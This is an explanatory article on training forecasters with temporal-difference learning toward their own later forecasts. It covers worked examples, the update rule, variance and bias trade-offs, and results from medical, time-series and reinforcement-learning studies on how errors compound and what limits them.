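# Training a forecaster toward its own later forecasts: how errors compound and what limits them

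## What does it mean to train a forecaster on its own later forecasts?

A forecaster is a person or a computer program that attaches a probability to a future event. Most forecasters of elections, court rulings or the weather revise their forecasts as news arrives. A revision chain is the sequence of forecasts that one forecaster makes about the same event, from the first to the last before the question resolves. A question resolves when its outcome becomes known. For a yes-or-no question, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

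To learn from such a chain, a program needs a target for each forecast, which is a number to move the forecast toward. Outcome-only training moves every forecast in the chain toward the final outcome. Temporal-difference (TD) learning moves each forecast toward a later forecast of the same event, and the last one toward the outcome. The simplest version uses the next forecast as the target, called a one-step target. Bootstrapping means using a model's own estimate as all or part of a target, and it allows training to begin before the outcome is known.

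In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel described a program that adjusted how it scored a board position so that the score came closer to one computed later in the game. Sutton extended this principle from game-playing to prediction in general in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), and proved that it converges on the right predictions in some simple cases.

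Sutton's opening example is forecasting whether it will rain on Saturday. The forecaster gives a 50% chance on Monday and 75% on Tuesday. A TD method can raise the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is made. Training only on outcomes has to wait until Saturday, then raises that forecast if it rained and lowers it if it didn't.

### One question, four forecasts

Suppose a program has to forecast whether a new bridge will open to traffic before 1 July. On 1 March, with the deck unfinished, the program gives a probability of 0.30. By 1 April the contractor has completed the deck, and the forecast rises to 0.40. In late April the safety inspection is delayed by some weeks, so the May forecast falls to 0.35. The bridge passes its inspection at the end of May, and the program gives 0.80 on 1 June. The bridge opens on 20 June, so the outcome is 1.

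| Date | Forecast | One-step target | After one-step update | Outcome-only target | After outcome-only update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 1 April | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.395 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1 May | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.395 | 1 | 0.415 |
| 1 June | 0.80 | 1 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 |

An update changes what the program would forecast if given the same evidence again. Each update in the table closes a tenth of the gap between forecast and target, and this fraction, 0.1, is called the step size. For March, the one-step calculation is 0.30 + 0.1 × (0.40 − 0.30) = 0.31, and the outcome-only calculation is 0.30 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.37. All the targets come from the forecasts before the update, so May's forecast moves toward June's original 0.80, not its revised 0.82.

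The April row is the odd one because one-step training lowers the forecast, from 0.40 to 0.395, even though the bridge did open. It does so because its target is May's forecast of 0.35. Outcome-only training raises the April forecast to 0.46. Lowering it may or may not be a mistake. An event with a probability of 0.2 still happens one time in five, so a single opening cannot settle whether 0.40 was too low given the evidence on 1 April. Either rule makes sense only as an average over many chains, which is also why the step size is small.

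In this round of one-step training, the outcome directly changes only the June forecast. The March forecast moves by 0.01, compared with 0.07 under outcome-only training. Both rules can use the same successive gaps in the chain, 0.10, −0.05, 0.45 and 0.20, which add up to 0.70, the gap between the March forecast and the outcome. Sutton used this identity to show that a program can do outcome-only training piece by piece if it applies each change in the forecast equally to all the forecasts before it. One-step training applies each change only to the forecast immediately before.

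Some language models that forecast the news are currently trained only on outcomes. In *Future-as-Label* (2026), by Turtel and colleagues, the model in training sees only information from before a chosen date, and a second language model, which is not trained, uses later information to determine what happened. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses the same set-up. One of its questions is whether the Trump administration would announce an end to, or a pause in, its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, and the model in training could read articles published up to 15 January. The outcomes were known by the time of training, so no later forecasts were needed in their place. Each training episode in *Future-as-Label* also consists of a single prediction, which the model does not revise.

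### The update rule and its symbols

The TD update usually appears in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". For a forecaster, the symbols translate as follows.

- **s** is the situation at the time of a forecast, for example everything the program had to go on at 1 March. **s′** is the next situation in the chain, 1 April.
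- **V(s)** is the forecast in situation s. In reinforcement learning V stands for value, the total reward that the program can expect from s onward. If the only reward is a payment of 1 when the event happens, that expected total equals the probability of the event, so the value and the forecast are the same number.
- **r** is the reward that arrives between s and s′. It is 0 until the question resolves. At resolution r is the outcome, and V(s′) is 0 because nothing remains to forecast.
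- **γ** (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the next forecast each time it serves as a target. Here it is 1: the probability that the bridge opens does not shrink because the opening lies further off.
- **α** (alpha) is the step size.

When r = 0 and γ = 1, the rule reduces to V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)], which gives the first three one-step entries in the table. The full rule gives the June entry, 0.80 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.80) = 0.82. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun makes the same translation for monthly forecasts of a presidential election, where s is 7 August, s′ is 7 September, r is 0 and γ is 1.

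The quantity in square brackets is the TD error, the gap between target and forecast in one particular chain. Training only on outcomes is called Monte Carlo estimation. In the book *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, Murphy (2025) writes it in the same form, but with the total reward received minus V(s) in the brackets. For a yes-or-no question, that total is the outcome. Sutton's two equations also differ only in that one uses the next prediction where the other uses the outcome.

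### Which of the two forecasts moves

TD learning closes the gap between 0.30 and 0.40 by moving only the March forecast. It holds the April forecast fixed as the target because the April forecast rests on more evidence.

In a table of four separate numbers this is easy to arrange. A neural network has no such table. It computes all its forecasts from shared parameters, an arrangement known as function approximation, and training can change a forecast only by changing the parameters, which move other forecasts too. Write w for the parameters and V_w(s) for the forecast they produce. The update becomes

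w ← w + α[r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s)] ∇V_w(s)

The last factor, the gradient, measures how strongly the forecast V_w(s) responds to each parameter. The target V_w(s′) depends on the same parameters, but the formula contains no gradient for it. Murphy calls the update a semi-gradient because it treats the target as a constant and is not gradient descent on any objective function. Programmers implement this by applying a "stop-gradient" operation to the target, as Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) do in the training loss of *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*.

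The bridge example shows what the stop-gradient prevents. Suppose training took an ordinary gradient step on half the sum of the squared gaps in the chain, again with a step size of 0.1 and four separately adjustable forecasts. The forecasts would move to 0.31, 0.385, 0.40 and 0.775. The June forecast, the best informed of the four, would fall from 0.80 to 0.775 even though the bridge opened, because it was further from May's 0.35 than from the outcome. Holding the target fixed stops later forecasts from moving toward earlier ones. But the resulting procedure doesn't descend any objective function, so it lacks the usual assurance that small enough steps make progress, and Murphy warns that it may diverge with nonlinear models such as neural networks.

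Retraining a forecaster between two forecasts causes a related problem, which Samuel encountered with his checkers program. The program compared the current position's score with the score it had saved for an earlier position. In the first experiments, the saved score had been computed before the latest adjustment to the scoring formula, so part of the difference came from the adjustment rather than the game, and the formula began to oscillate. Samuel fixed this by rescoring the earlier position after each adjustment and saving the new score. Sutton's update avoids the same problem by computing both predictions with the same parameters. If the bridge program's developers had retrained it in mid-April, they would need to compare the May forecast with what the retrained program predicts from the evidence of 1 April, which may differ from the recorded 0.40.

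### Step residual and forecast error

Two quantities measure how far off a forecast in a chain is. The step residual is the gap between the forecast and the average of the forecasts that follow it. The forecast error is the gap between the forecast and the true probability given what was known at the time.

The step residual depends on the average next forecast, so a single large TD error doesn't show that the earlier forecast was unsound. The bridge program's forecast jumped from 0.35 in May to 0.80 in June, a TD error of 0.45, but the May forecast may still have been sound. Suppose that in situations like the one in May, the inspection goes well a quarter of the time, and the program then gives 0.80. The other three quarters of the time it goes badly, and the program gives 0.20. The average next forecast is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.35, the same as the May forecast. The step residual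 is therefore zero, and the jump of 0.45 reflects the good inspection result.

Anyone with records of many chains can estimate a step residual by comparing forecasts made in similar situations with the average of the forecasts that came next. The questions don't need to have resolved, unless the forecast is the last in its chain, because then the outcome is what comes next. Forecast error can't be estimated this way, because the program's records don't contain the true probability. The only evidence of it comes from the outcomes of many similar questions.

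A forecast can therefore have a large error even when its step residual is zero. Suppose the May and June forecasts are the same as before, but the true probabilities in June are 0.60 after a good inspection and 0 after a bad one. Both June forecasts are then 0.20 too high. The true probability in May is 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.15, so the May forecast of 0.35 is also 0.20 too high. Its step residual is still zero, so one-step training would, on average, leave it unchanged.

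Xu and colleagues distinguish the same two quantities in their work on critics, which are models that predict at each step of a task the reward the task will finally earn. They give the one-step residual and the error in the predicted value separate symbols, and they point out that a small training loss does not guarantee a small value error, since the loss measures only the residuals. When the loss falls during one-step training, a developer can therefore conclude that the forecasts in the chain are becoming more consistent with each other, but not that they are becoming more accurate.

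The main difficulty with the method is that a wrong later forecast trains the earlier one toward a wrong value. Sutton accepted in 1988 that the predictions used as targets would inevitably contain errors. In the bridge example, such errors can spoil a correct forecast. If the program had given the correct 0.15 in May, its average target would still have been 0.35. One update would have moved the forecast to 0.17 on average, and further updates would have kept moving it toward 0.35 as long as the June forecasts stayed too high.

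## Why use a later forecast as the label when the outcome would be unbiased?

The outcome has a good claim to be the label because, averaged over many questions on which a forecaster has the same evidence, it approaches the true probability, however badly the forecaster does later in the chain. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, proves this for a whole chain at once. When a single resolved outcome is used to score every dated forecast, a forecaster reaches the best possible expected score only if each forecast equals the true probability given the evidence at its date.

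Outcomes come late, and a single one, such as a bridge opening, is weak evidence about whether a forecast was sound. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems built on language models, describes outcome rewards as sparse and delayed. The next forecast arrives sooner. If that forecast is right, it also matches the outcome on average and varies less than the outcome does.

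### The average of the next forecast

Write Y for the outcome, I for what the forecaster knows now and I′ for what it will know at the next revision. An ideal forecaster gives the expected value of Y given its information, which for a yes-or-no question is the probability of the event. Its present forecast is p = E[Y | I] and its next one is p′ = E[Y | I′]. If the forecaster forgets nothing, so that I′ includes everything in I, then

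E[p′ | I] = E[ E[Y | I′] | I ] = E[Y | I] = p

The first step substitutes the definition of p′. The second uses the law of iterated expectations. If we average the outcome separately for each piece of news that might arrive, then average those averages over the possible news, we get the same result as averaging the outcome directly. The true probabilities in the bridge example, 0.15 in May and then 0.60 or 0 in June, satisfy this law.

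If the next forecast is right, it is therefore an unbiased label for the current one, but the bridge program's June forecasts were not right.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026) proved in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* that a chain of forecasts is calibrated if and only if the forecasts, with the outcome added at the end, form a martingale. They call a chain calibrated if each forecast matches the probability of the outcome given all the forecasts so far. Like the proof above, their result requires each forecast to use at least all the information that the earlier ones used.

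### Less scatter around the same average

The outcome's variance around an ideal forecast splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = E[(p′ − p)² | I] + E[p′(1 − p′) | I]

The variance of a 0-or-1 outcome label is the variance of the next forecast plus the uncertainty that remains after the next piece of news. A one-step label is the next forecast, so it has only the first part of that variance and is never noisier than the outcome.

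For the bridge in May, the outcome has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, and a correct June forecast has a variance of 0.0675. The reduction is only about half because the inspection resolves so much of the uncertainty. News often changes a forecast less than that. Suppose a forecast of 0.50 is equally likely to move to 0.45 or 0.55. The next forecast then has a variance of 0.0025, against 0.25 for the outcome. Estimating the 0.50 with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 outcomes but only 25 next forecasts.

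That comparison overstates the method's advantage because it uses next forecasts that are already correct. A program in training has to learn those forecasts from outcomes too. The method saves data only if the program can learn the later forecasts from more chains than pass through the earlier situation.

### A new position that leads to a familiar one

Sutton illustrated the advantage with a board game. A player knows from long experience that a certain position is bad, leading to a loss 90% of the time. In one game the player reaches a new position, moves into the bad one, and then wins anyway. Outcome-only training pairs the new position with the win and rates it as promising. One-step training pairs it with the bad position and moves its rating toward a 10% chance of winning. If the bad position's rating is right, 10% is the better estimate, because the win came from luck later in the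 game. If the player had lost, outcome-only training would have treated the new position as a certain loss, and 10% would still have been closer.

A later forecast can be a better label than the outcome even when the forecast is wrong. If the true probability is 0.10, a single outcome misses it by 0.9 in one game out of ten and by 0.1 in the rest, which gives a root-mean-square error of 0.30. If the program rates the bad position at 0.20, twice the correct value, that label is always off by 0.10, a third of the typical error of one outcome. Averaging outcomes over n games reduces their error to 0.30/√n, which equals the forecast's error at nine games. After more than nine games, the averaged outcomes are the better label, unless the program has corrected its rating of the bad position by then.

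### The random walk

Sutton then compared the methods on a random walk with known probabilities. The walk has seven positions in a row, A to G. It starts in the middle, at D, and moves one place left or right with equal probability until it reaches an end. The outcome is 1 if the walk ends at G and 0 if it ends at A. The true probabilities of ending at G are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6 from B to F. After one step from D, the correct forecast is either 1/3 or 2/3, and its variance is one ninth of the outcome's.

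Sutton generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and trained on them with seven values of λ (lambda). A value of 0 gives one-step training, 1 gives outcome-only training, and values in between mix the two. He measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the learned forecasts and the true probabilities, averaged over the 100 sets.

In the first experiment, the program went through the same ten walks repeatedly until its forecasts stopped changing. One-step training had the lowest error and outcome-only training had the highest. In the second experiment, the program saw each training set once, starting with every forecast at 0.5. Outcome-only training again had the highest error at every step size, but the best λ was about 0.3. With the best step size for each λ, the errors on Sutton's plot lie between roughly 0.10 and 0.20.

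One-step training lost its advantage in the second experiment because, as in the bridge example, a single pass carries the outcome back only to the last forecast. If the first walk goes D, E, F, G, only the forecast at F changes. A second pass through the same walk would change E, and a third would change D. Sutton pointed out that a program could avoid this delay by updating the forecasts in each walk backwards from the end. The program would then have to wait for the outcome before learning anything.

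### What each method makes of the same data

Outcome-only training performed poorly in the first experiment even though it minimises the squared error on the training outcomes. Sutton explained this by proving that one-step training, repeated on a fixed set of data, converges to different forecasts, the ones that would be exactly right if the maximum-likelihood model of the process were true.

The maximum-likelihood model makes the observed data most probable. For a coin that has landed heads seven times in ten, it gives heads a probability of 0.7. For a chain of situations, it sets the probability of moving from one situation to another to the observed frequency of that move. The proof applies to linear forecasts with a small enough step size, and the situations must be distinct enough for the program to adjust each one's forecast independently.

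Suppose a program has records of twelve bridges that passed inspection, nine of which opened on time. Only one of the twelve had changed contractor before inspection, and it opened late. Outcome-only training therefore gives a bridge with a new contractor a 0 probability of opening on time, which fits the records perfectly. One-step training instead uses the transition from changing contractor to passing inspection. Since nine of the twelve bridges that passed inspection opened on time, it gives a probability of 0.75.

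If a passed inspection makes the contractor's history irrelevant, 0.75 is the better forecast for the next bridge that changes contractor. This condition is the Markov assumption, which holds that the current situation contains everything in the past that bears on the future. If a new contractor causes delays even after a passed inspection, 0.75 is too high. More records of the same kind will not fully correct it, though training only on outcomes would eventually produce the right forecast.

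Sutton gave the same warning about the board game. If the bad position always led to a win when it followed the new position, its overall record would be the wrong label for the new position. He called this an odd case and expected that using the sequence of situations would help more often than it misled. This is a judgement about typical problems, and his theorem doesn't show whether it is right.

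### When chains cross

Sutton's theorem identifies the forecasts each method converges to, but not the size of the gain. Cheikhi and Russo (2023) derived the size in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* for large data sets, under the Markov assumption and with a separate forecast for every situation.

Cheikhi and Russo's introductory example is a shop that tests 100 versions of a web page. Visitors who click go to a common checkout page, where some of them buy. Outcome-only training estimates each version's sales rate from its own visitors alone. TD learning multiplies each version's click rate by a purchase rate estimated from everyone who reached the checkout, whichever version they saw. They call this sharing of data "trajectory pooling".

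They measure it with a coefficient that equals the ratio of the two methods' mean squared errors as the data set grows. For a starting situation s, the coefficient is a weighted average, over every situation s′ that can follow (including s itself), of the fraction of all visits to s′ that come after a visit to s. Each weight is the expected number of visits to s′ from s, multiplied by the variance of the one-step label at s′.

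Suppose 10% of visitors click on each version and 10% of those who click then buy. The weight on the page is 0.0009, and its fraction is 1, because no other version's visitors help to estimate its click rate. The weight on the checkout is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, and its fraction is 0.01, because each version supplies a hundredth of the traffic. The coefficient is (0.0009 × 1 + 0.009 × 0.01) / 0.0099 = 0.1. TD learning therefore has a tenth of the mean squared error of training on the outcome, and most of that remaining error comes from estimating the click rate.

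Cheikhi and Russo also simulated chains of up to 120 steps with five possible situations at each step. With 2,000 chains of the full length, TD learning's mean squared error was about five times smaller than that of outcome-only training. For the difference in value between two starting situations, its error was up to 100 times smaller. Chains from both starting situations soon reach a common one, and an error in the forecast there affects both estimates equally, so it cancels in the difference. The remaining error depends on how soon the chains cross, not on how long they are. This cancellation helps a forecaster that has to rank two options but not one that has to state a probability, because each individual estimate still contains the shared error.

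The benefit disappears when chains do not cross. In a second simulation, with chains of 20 steps, Cheikhi and Russo varied the step at which chains from different starting points first met. TD learning's advantage shrank as the chains met later, and the two methods gave identical estimates when the chains met only at the end.

A detailed record of the past has the same effect. If the program labels the checkout with the version of the page that led to it, it sees 100 separate checkouts and can't pool data across them. Keeping the whole history automatically makes the Markov assumption true, but the chains may then have no states in common. Discarding some history lets chains share states, but could lose information that matters. Cheikhi and Russo left open how a program should balance the two when it learns its own description of the situation.

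### Forecasts for patients

Medical records plausibly contain many chains that cross, because patients with different histories can arrive at similar conditions. *Temporally-Consistent Survival Analysis* (Maystre and Russo, 2022) applies the idea to survival analysis, the statistics of how long an event such as death takes to occur. It uses the rule that the probability of surviving k more steps from now equals the average probability of surviving k − 1 steps from the next situation. For each pair of successive visits, the algorithm's targets are what happened at the next step and, for all later steps, the model's own predictions from the next visit. It refits the model to these targets until the model stops changing.

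The first test used simulated treatments that influence survival only by making a patient healthy or sick, with ten patients per treatment. TD learning ranked the treatments more accurately as their number grew, even though the data on each one stayed the same, because it used data from all the patients to estimate survival from the healthy and sick states. Landmarking, the standard method, trains on the observed survival time from every visit and could not share data in this way.

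The real data came from 312 patients with a rare liver disease and 467 with HIV. More than half the patients in each study had no recorded event by the end of observation. On the liver data, TD learning converged to a better model than landmarking did. On the HIV data, it also beat landmarking but ranked patients only about as well as a model trained on their first visits. The HIV study tracked only one changing measurement, the CD4 cell count, so later visits may have added little information.

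Maystre and Russo assume that the measurements at one visit contain everything relevant from earlier visits, and they ignore the time between visits. They acknowledge that training on first visits alone may be less biased if the assumption fails. *Temporally consistent survival prediction for non-uniform longitudinal data* (Fah, Greiner and Dixon, 2026) accounts for uneven gaps between visits and tests its method on six data sets. On the three with short records, the method scored best on two measures of accuracy and had mixed results on two others. On the three with long records, it ranked cases about as well as the competing methods and did better on the other three measures.

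Intensive care supplies much denser chains. *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit* (Frost, Li and Harris, 2024) used records of about 65,000 patients from a Boston hospital, most of them for training, and tested the models again on 21,000 patients in Salzburg. The TD model was trained, without discounting, toward its own forecast from the first measurement taken at least 24 hours later, or toward the patient's survival or death if the stay ended before then. Five groups of comparison models with the same network design were trained directly on whether the patient died within 1, 3, 7, 14 or 28 days.

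The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5. The comparison column shows the best directly trained model in each row.

| Death within | Boston, best comparison | Boston, TD | Salzburg, best comparison | Salzburg, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.901 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.865 |
| 3 days | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.799 | 0.823 |
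| 7 days | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.741 | 0.797 |
| 14 days | 0.809 | 0.838 | 0.712 | 0.792 |
| 28 days | 0.801 | 0.839 | 0.692 | 0.788 |

Direct training predicted deaths within a day better, when little can happen between forecast and outcome. TD learning did better over longer periods, and its lead was wider at the hospital that had supplied no training data. Distant outcomes were also poor labels for the comparison models. In Boston, the one that best predicted death within 28 days had been trained on deaths within three days.

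These results are the strongest support for the method on real events, but AUROC measures only ranking, so halving every forecast would leave the scores unchanged. Frost and colleagues also did not train a comparison model on the exact outcome at the end of the TD chain, which was death within 28 days as judged from the last part of the stay. The comparison models' labels counted days from each measurement, so some of the gap may come from the choice of outcome.

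The TD model saw up to 396 measurements from the previous seven days, together with age, gender and weight. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that this may not reveal a patient's true condition. No two patients have identical records, so pooling depends on the network treating similar records alike. Because of the seven-day limit, a later forecast can also lack measurements that an earlier one used. The proof from iterated expectations then holds only if the lost measurements no longer matter.

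### Forecasts while the true values are on their way

A program that predicts electricity use for the next 48 hours must wait 48 hours to check the whole prediction. Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, used TD-style labels to train the program during the wait. After one time step, the label for the earlier prediction combines the first true value with new predictions for the remaining steps, and the program gives less weight to the more distant ones. The program also trains by replaying recent sequences whose true values have all arrived.

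The forecaster's input is only the latest 96 values. Each step adds a new value and drops the oldest, so the later forecast lacks a value that the earlier one used. The method has to assume that the dropped value would improve the later forecast very little.

Lau and colleagues tested TD-style labels and replay of complete outcomes, separately and together. On the electricity data, with a linear model predicting 48 steps ahead, the mean squared error was 26.8 with neither, 30.7 with TD-style labels alone, 6.41 with replay alone and 6.18 with both. Across three data sets, three models and three prediction lengths, adding TD-style labels to replay lowered the error in 17 of 27 comparisons, never by more than 8%, and raised it in seven. TD-style labels helped most just after a sudden change in the data, when the replayed outcomes were already out of date.

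## What ties a chain of forecasts to what really happens?

Every experiment described so far had real observations in its training data. Sutton's random walks ended at A or G, and the intensive-care records ended in survival or death. The update rule still runs without outcomes, but nothing in it favours accurate forecasts over inaccurate ones. Consider a program that always gives every event a probability of 0.5. Each of its forecasts equals the next, so every step residual is zero, as it would be if the program always gave 0.9.

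### Consistent forecasts without outcomes

Let F be the list of a program's forecasts, one for each situation. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities, in which the row for a situation gives the probability of each situation that can come next. Then PF is the list of average next forecasts, and the step residuals are all zero when

F = PF

Any constant list solves the equation, because the entries in each row of P add up to 1 and the average of identical numbers is that same number.

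It has other solutions too. Add two final situations, "happened" and "didn't happen", each of which leads only to itself, and let u and v be the forecasts the program gives there. If F = PF, then F also equals P²F, P³F and so on, so each forecast equals the average forecast any number of steps later. If every question eventually resolves, that average comes to depend only on u and v:

F(s) = u·p(s) + v·[1 − p(s)]

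Here p(s) is the true probability of the event in situation s. The forecasts are all correct only if u = 1 and v = 0. If both are 0.5, the program always answers 0.5. If u = 0 and v = 1, it answers 1 − p(s), the probability that the event won't happen, and these forecasts are as consistent as the correct ones.

In Sutton's random walk, F = PF requires each forecast between the ends to equal the average of its two neighbours, so any forecasts that lie on a straight line satisfy it.

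| Steps from A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Backwards | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Too cautious | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The real outcomes fix the values at the two ends, 0 at A and 1 at G. Only the true probabilities satisfy both the equation and these end values. Sutton built the end values into the problem by defining every training sequence to end with a real outcome. For the same reason, Arun considers a final reward based on the real outcome essential to recursive forecasting, which rewards a model for predicting its own next forecast.

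If a record has no outcome, the result of one-step training depends on the initial forecasts. The last forecast has no target, so if each forecast can be adjusted separately, the last one stays where it is and training pulls the earlier ones toward it. This helps if the last forecast is about right, but the training loss falls either way.

### Training that moves both forecasts

In 1995 Baird proposed the residual-gradient method, which performs true gradient descent on the squared step residual. This gives it gradient descent's convergence guarantees, but the target is no longer fixed, so training also moves the later forecast toward the earlier one.

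Suppose a program gives a probability of 0.30 in March and 0.80 in June for a question that has not resolved. No relevant news arrived in between, and 0.80 is right for both dates. One-step training keeps the June forecast fixed and raises the March forecast to 0.80. The residual-gradient method moves both by equal amounts until they meet at 0.55, where the residual is zero but both forecasts are wrong.

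Including outcomes in training doesn't always make the forecasts correct. Suppose four bridges in five pass inspection, those that pass always open on time, and the others never do. The correct forecasts are 0.80 before the inspection, 1 after a pass and 0 after a failure. If a program minimises the average squared gap between successive forecasts, including the gap to the outcome, it settles on 0.80, 0.90 and 0.40 instead. It gives a bridge that has failed inspection a 40% chance of opening on time, although none ever does. The squared gaps in a chain add up to 0.08 on average for these forecasts and 0.16 for the correct ones, so the wrong forecasts have the lower loss.

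The cause is that the average squared gap is larger than the squared step residual. For a forecast F(s) and the next forecast F(s′),

E[(F(s) − F(s′))²] = (F(s) − E[F(s′)])² + Var[F(s′)]

The last term is the variance of the next forecast. An accurate forecaster needs that variance, because its forecasts have to change when news arrives. Minimising the left side penalises those changes and pulls forecasts made after good news and those made after bad news toward each other.

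The standard remedy, double sampling, is also associated with Baird. It uses two independent next situations, s′ and s″, that follow the same s. The average of (F(s) − F(s′))·(F(s) − F(s″)) is the squared step residual, with no variance term. A simulator can supply the second sample by returning to s and running forward again, but on a real bridge we can observe only one next inspection from each s. Training with a fixed target needs only one next forecast, because the average of F(s) − F(s′) over many chains is the step residual.

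Even a simulator can supply the wrong second sample. If a crack that the program can't detect has already determined the inspection result, rewinding the simulator to the day before the inspection leaves the crack in place. The second result then always matches the first, and training again settles on 0.90 and 0.40. The second sample has to come from a different bridge for which the program has the same evidence.

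### Small Bellman error, large value error

In reinforcement learning, F = PF with rewards and a discount factor added is the Bellman equation. The step residual is then called the Bellman error, and the forecast error is called the value error. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, examined how much the first reveals about the second. They start from the identity

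Bellman error = value error − γ × average value error at the next step

Errors in the same direction mostly cancel when each forecast is compared with the next. If one critic is 1 too high everywhere and another is 1 too high or too low at random, their value errors are equally large. But with a discount factor of 0.99, the Bellman error is 0.01 for the first and averages about 1 for the second. Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error from about 0.5 to 100. The upper limit is 1/(1 − γ), so it grows without bound as the discount factor γ approaches 1, the value that a forecaster of probabilities uses. At that value, known outcomes have to limit the error instead, since a forecast's error along a fixed path equals the sum of the later residuals, as Xu and colleagues showed.

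That range assumes that the Bellman errors cover every situation that can follow. If the data lack even one relevant transition, infinitely many wrong solutions can fit the data exactly. In an example from Fujimoto and colleagues, two situations both have a true value of zero, and the data contain only the step from the first to the second. A critic can give the first situation any value C and the second C/γ. On the data, its Bellman error is then zero, but its value error is C. The record of an unresolved question also lacks a transition, the one that follows its latest forecast.

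To see whether this matters in practice, they trained critics on five simulated robot tasks using three methods. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation, as Baird's method does. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the target fixed and updates it at intervals. The third method trained directly on the observed returns. The simulations had no randomness, so the double-sampling problem could not explain any difference between the methods.

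With a million transitions from the robot controller being evaluated, residual minimisation had the lowest Bellman error but typically the largest value error. Training on returns had the highest Bellman error. Fujimoto and colleagues then trained the two Bellman-based methods on data from noisier versions of the controller, which left out situations that the original would reach. The table shows the results for a simulated humanoid, with Bellman error as a mean square and value error as a fraction of the average true value.

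| Noise in the data | Bellman error, both sides move | Value error, both sides move | Bellman error, fixed target | Value error, fixed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

As the noise increased, residual minimisation's Bellman error fell to a sixteenth of its original level, but its value error rose tenfold. At the highest noise level, the fixed-target method's Bellman error was almost 7,000 times as large as residual minimisation's, but its value error was about six times smaller. The fixed-target method was also more accurate on every noisy data set for the other four robots, although its value error usually rose with the noise.

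Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats situations missing from the data. A neural network may estimate the value of such a situation reasonably well from similar ones it has seen. The fixed-target method uses that estimate unchanged, whereas residual minimisation can change it to reduce the loss. The fixed-target method's advantage therefore depends on the estimate being good. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that a round of fixed-target training reduces the largest error on the data if the largest average error in the next values, after discounting, is smaller than the largest current error.

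Bellman error still correlated strongly with value error among critics trained by the same method, when measured on data from the controller itself. A developer with complete chains can therefore use the loss to follow one method's progress, but not to decide which of two methods forecasts better. These experiments concern robot returns rather than probabilities, but the cancellation follows from the identity, so it also applies to forecasts of events.

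### How fast an outcome reaches the early forecasts

Even when a chain has an outcome, one-step training takes a long time to carry it back to the start. Suppose a program trains repeatedly on the same chain, adjusts each forecast separately, and updates every forecast once per pass using the values from before that pass. Let S(N, k) be the weight of the outcome in a forecast N links away after k passes, with the rest of the weight on the program's original forecasts. The last forecast before the outcome has N = 1. With step size α,

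S(N, k + 1) = (1 − α)·S(N, k) + α·S(N − 1, k)

and S(0, k) = 1, because the outcome is its own value from the start.

The same equation describes a coin that lands heads with probability α. To have at least N heads after k + 1 tosses, either the last toss is tails and the first k tosses gave at least N heads, or the last toss is heads and the first k gave at least N − 1. The share that has arrived is therefore the probability of at least N heads in k tosses:

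S(N, k) = P[Binomial(k, α) ≥ N]

The March forecast for the bridge was four links from the outcome, so with a step size of 0.1, half of the outcome's effect reaches it after 37 training passes. For a question with 120 daily forecasts, half reaches the first forecast after about 1,200 passes, which is roughly the number of links divided by the step size. About 2% of the effect has arrived after 1,000 passes and 90% after about 1,340. Training every forecast directly on the outcome gets half of the effect to each one in seven passes, however long the chain is.

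During the wait, the early forecasts move toward the program's own later ones. After 600 passes, the first of the 120 forecasts is a weighted average of the original forecasts made roughly 45 to 75 days later, and the outcome has had practically no effect on it. The delay is hard to see in the training loss. Suppose every forecast starts at 0.5 and the outcome is 1. After 1,200 passes, the first forecast is about 0.75, still 0.25 below the outcome, but no two successive forecasts differ by more than 0.02.

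Updating the chain backwards from the outcome, as Sutton suggested, lets the outcome affect the first forecast in a single pass. With a step size of 0.1, each link passes on only a tenth of the change, so the effect is tiny. It still takes about 1,080 passes for half of the outcome's full effect to reach the first forecast. A larger step size speeds this up whether the chain is updated forwards or backwards, but each forecast then averages over fewer chains.

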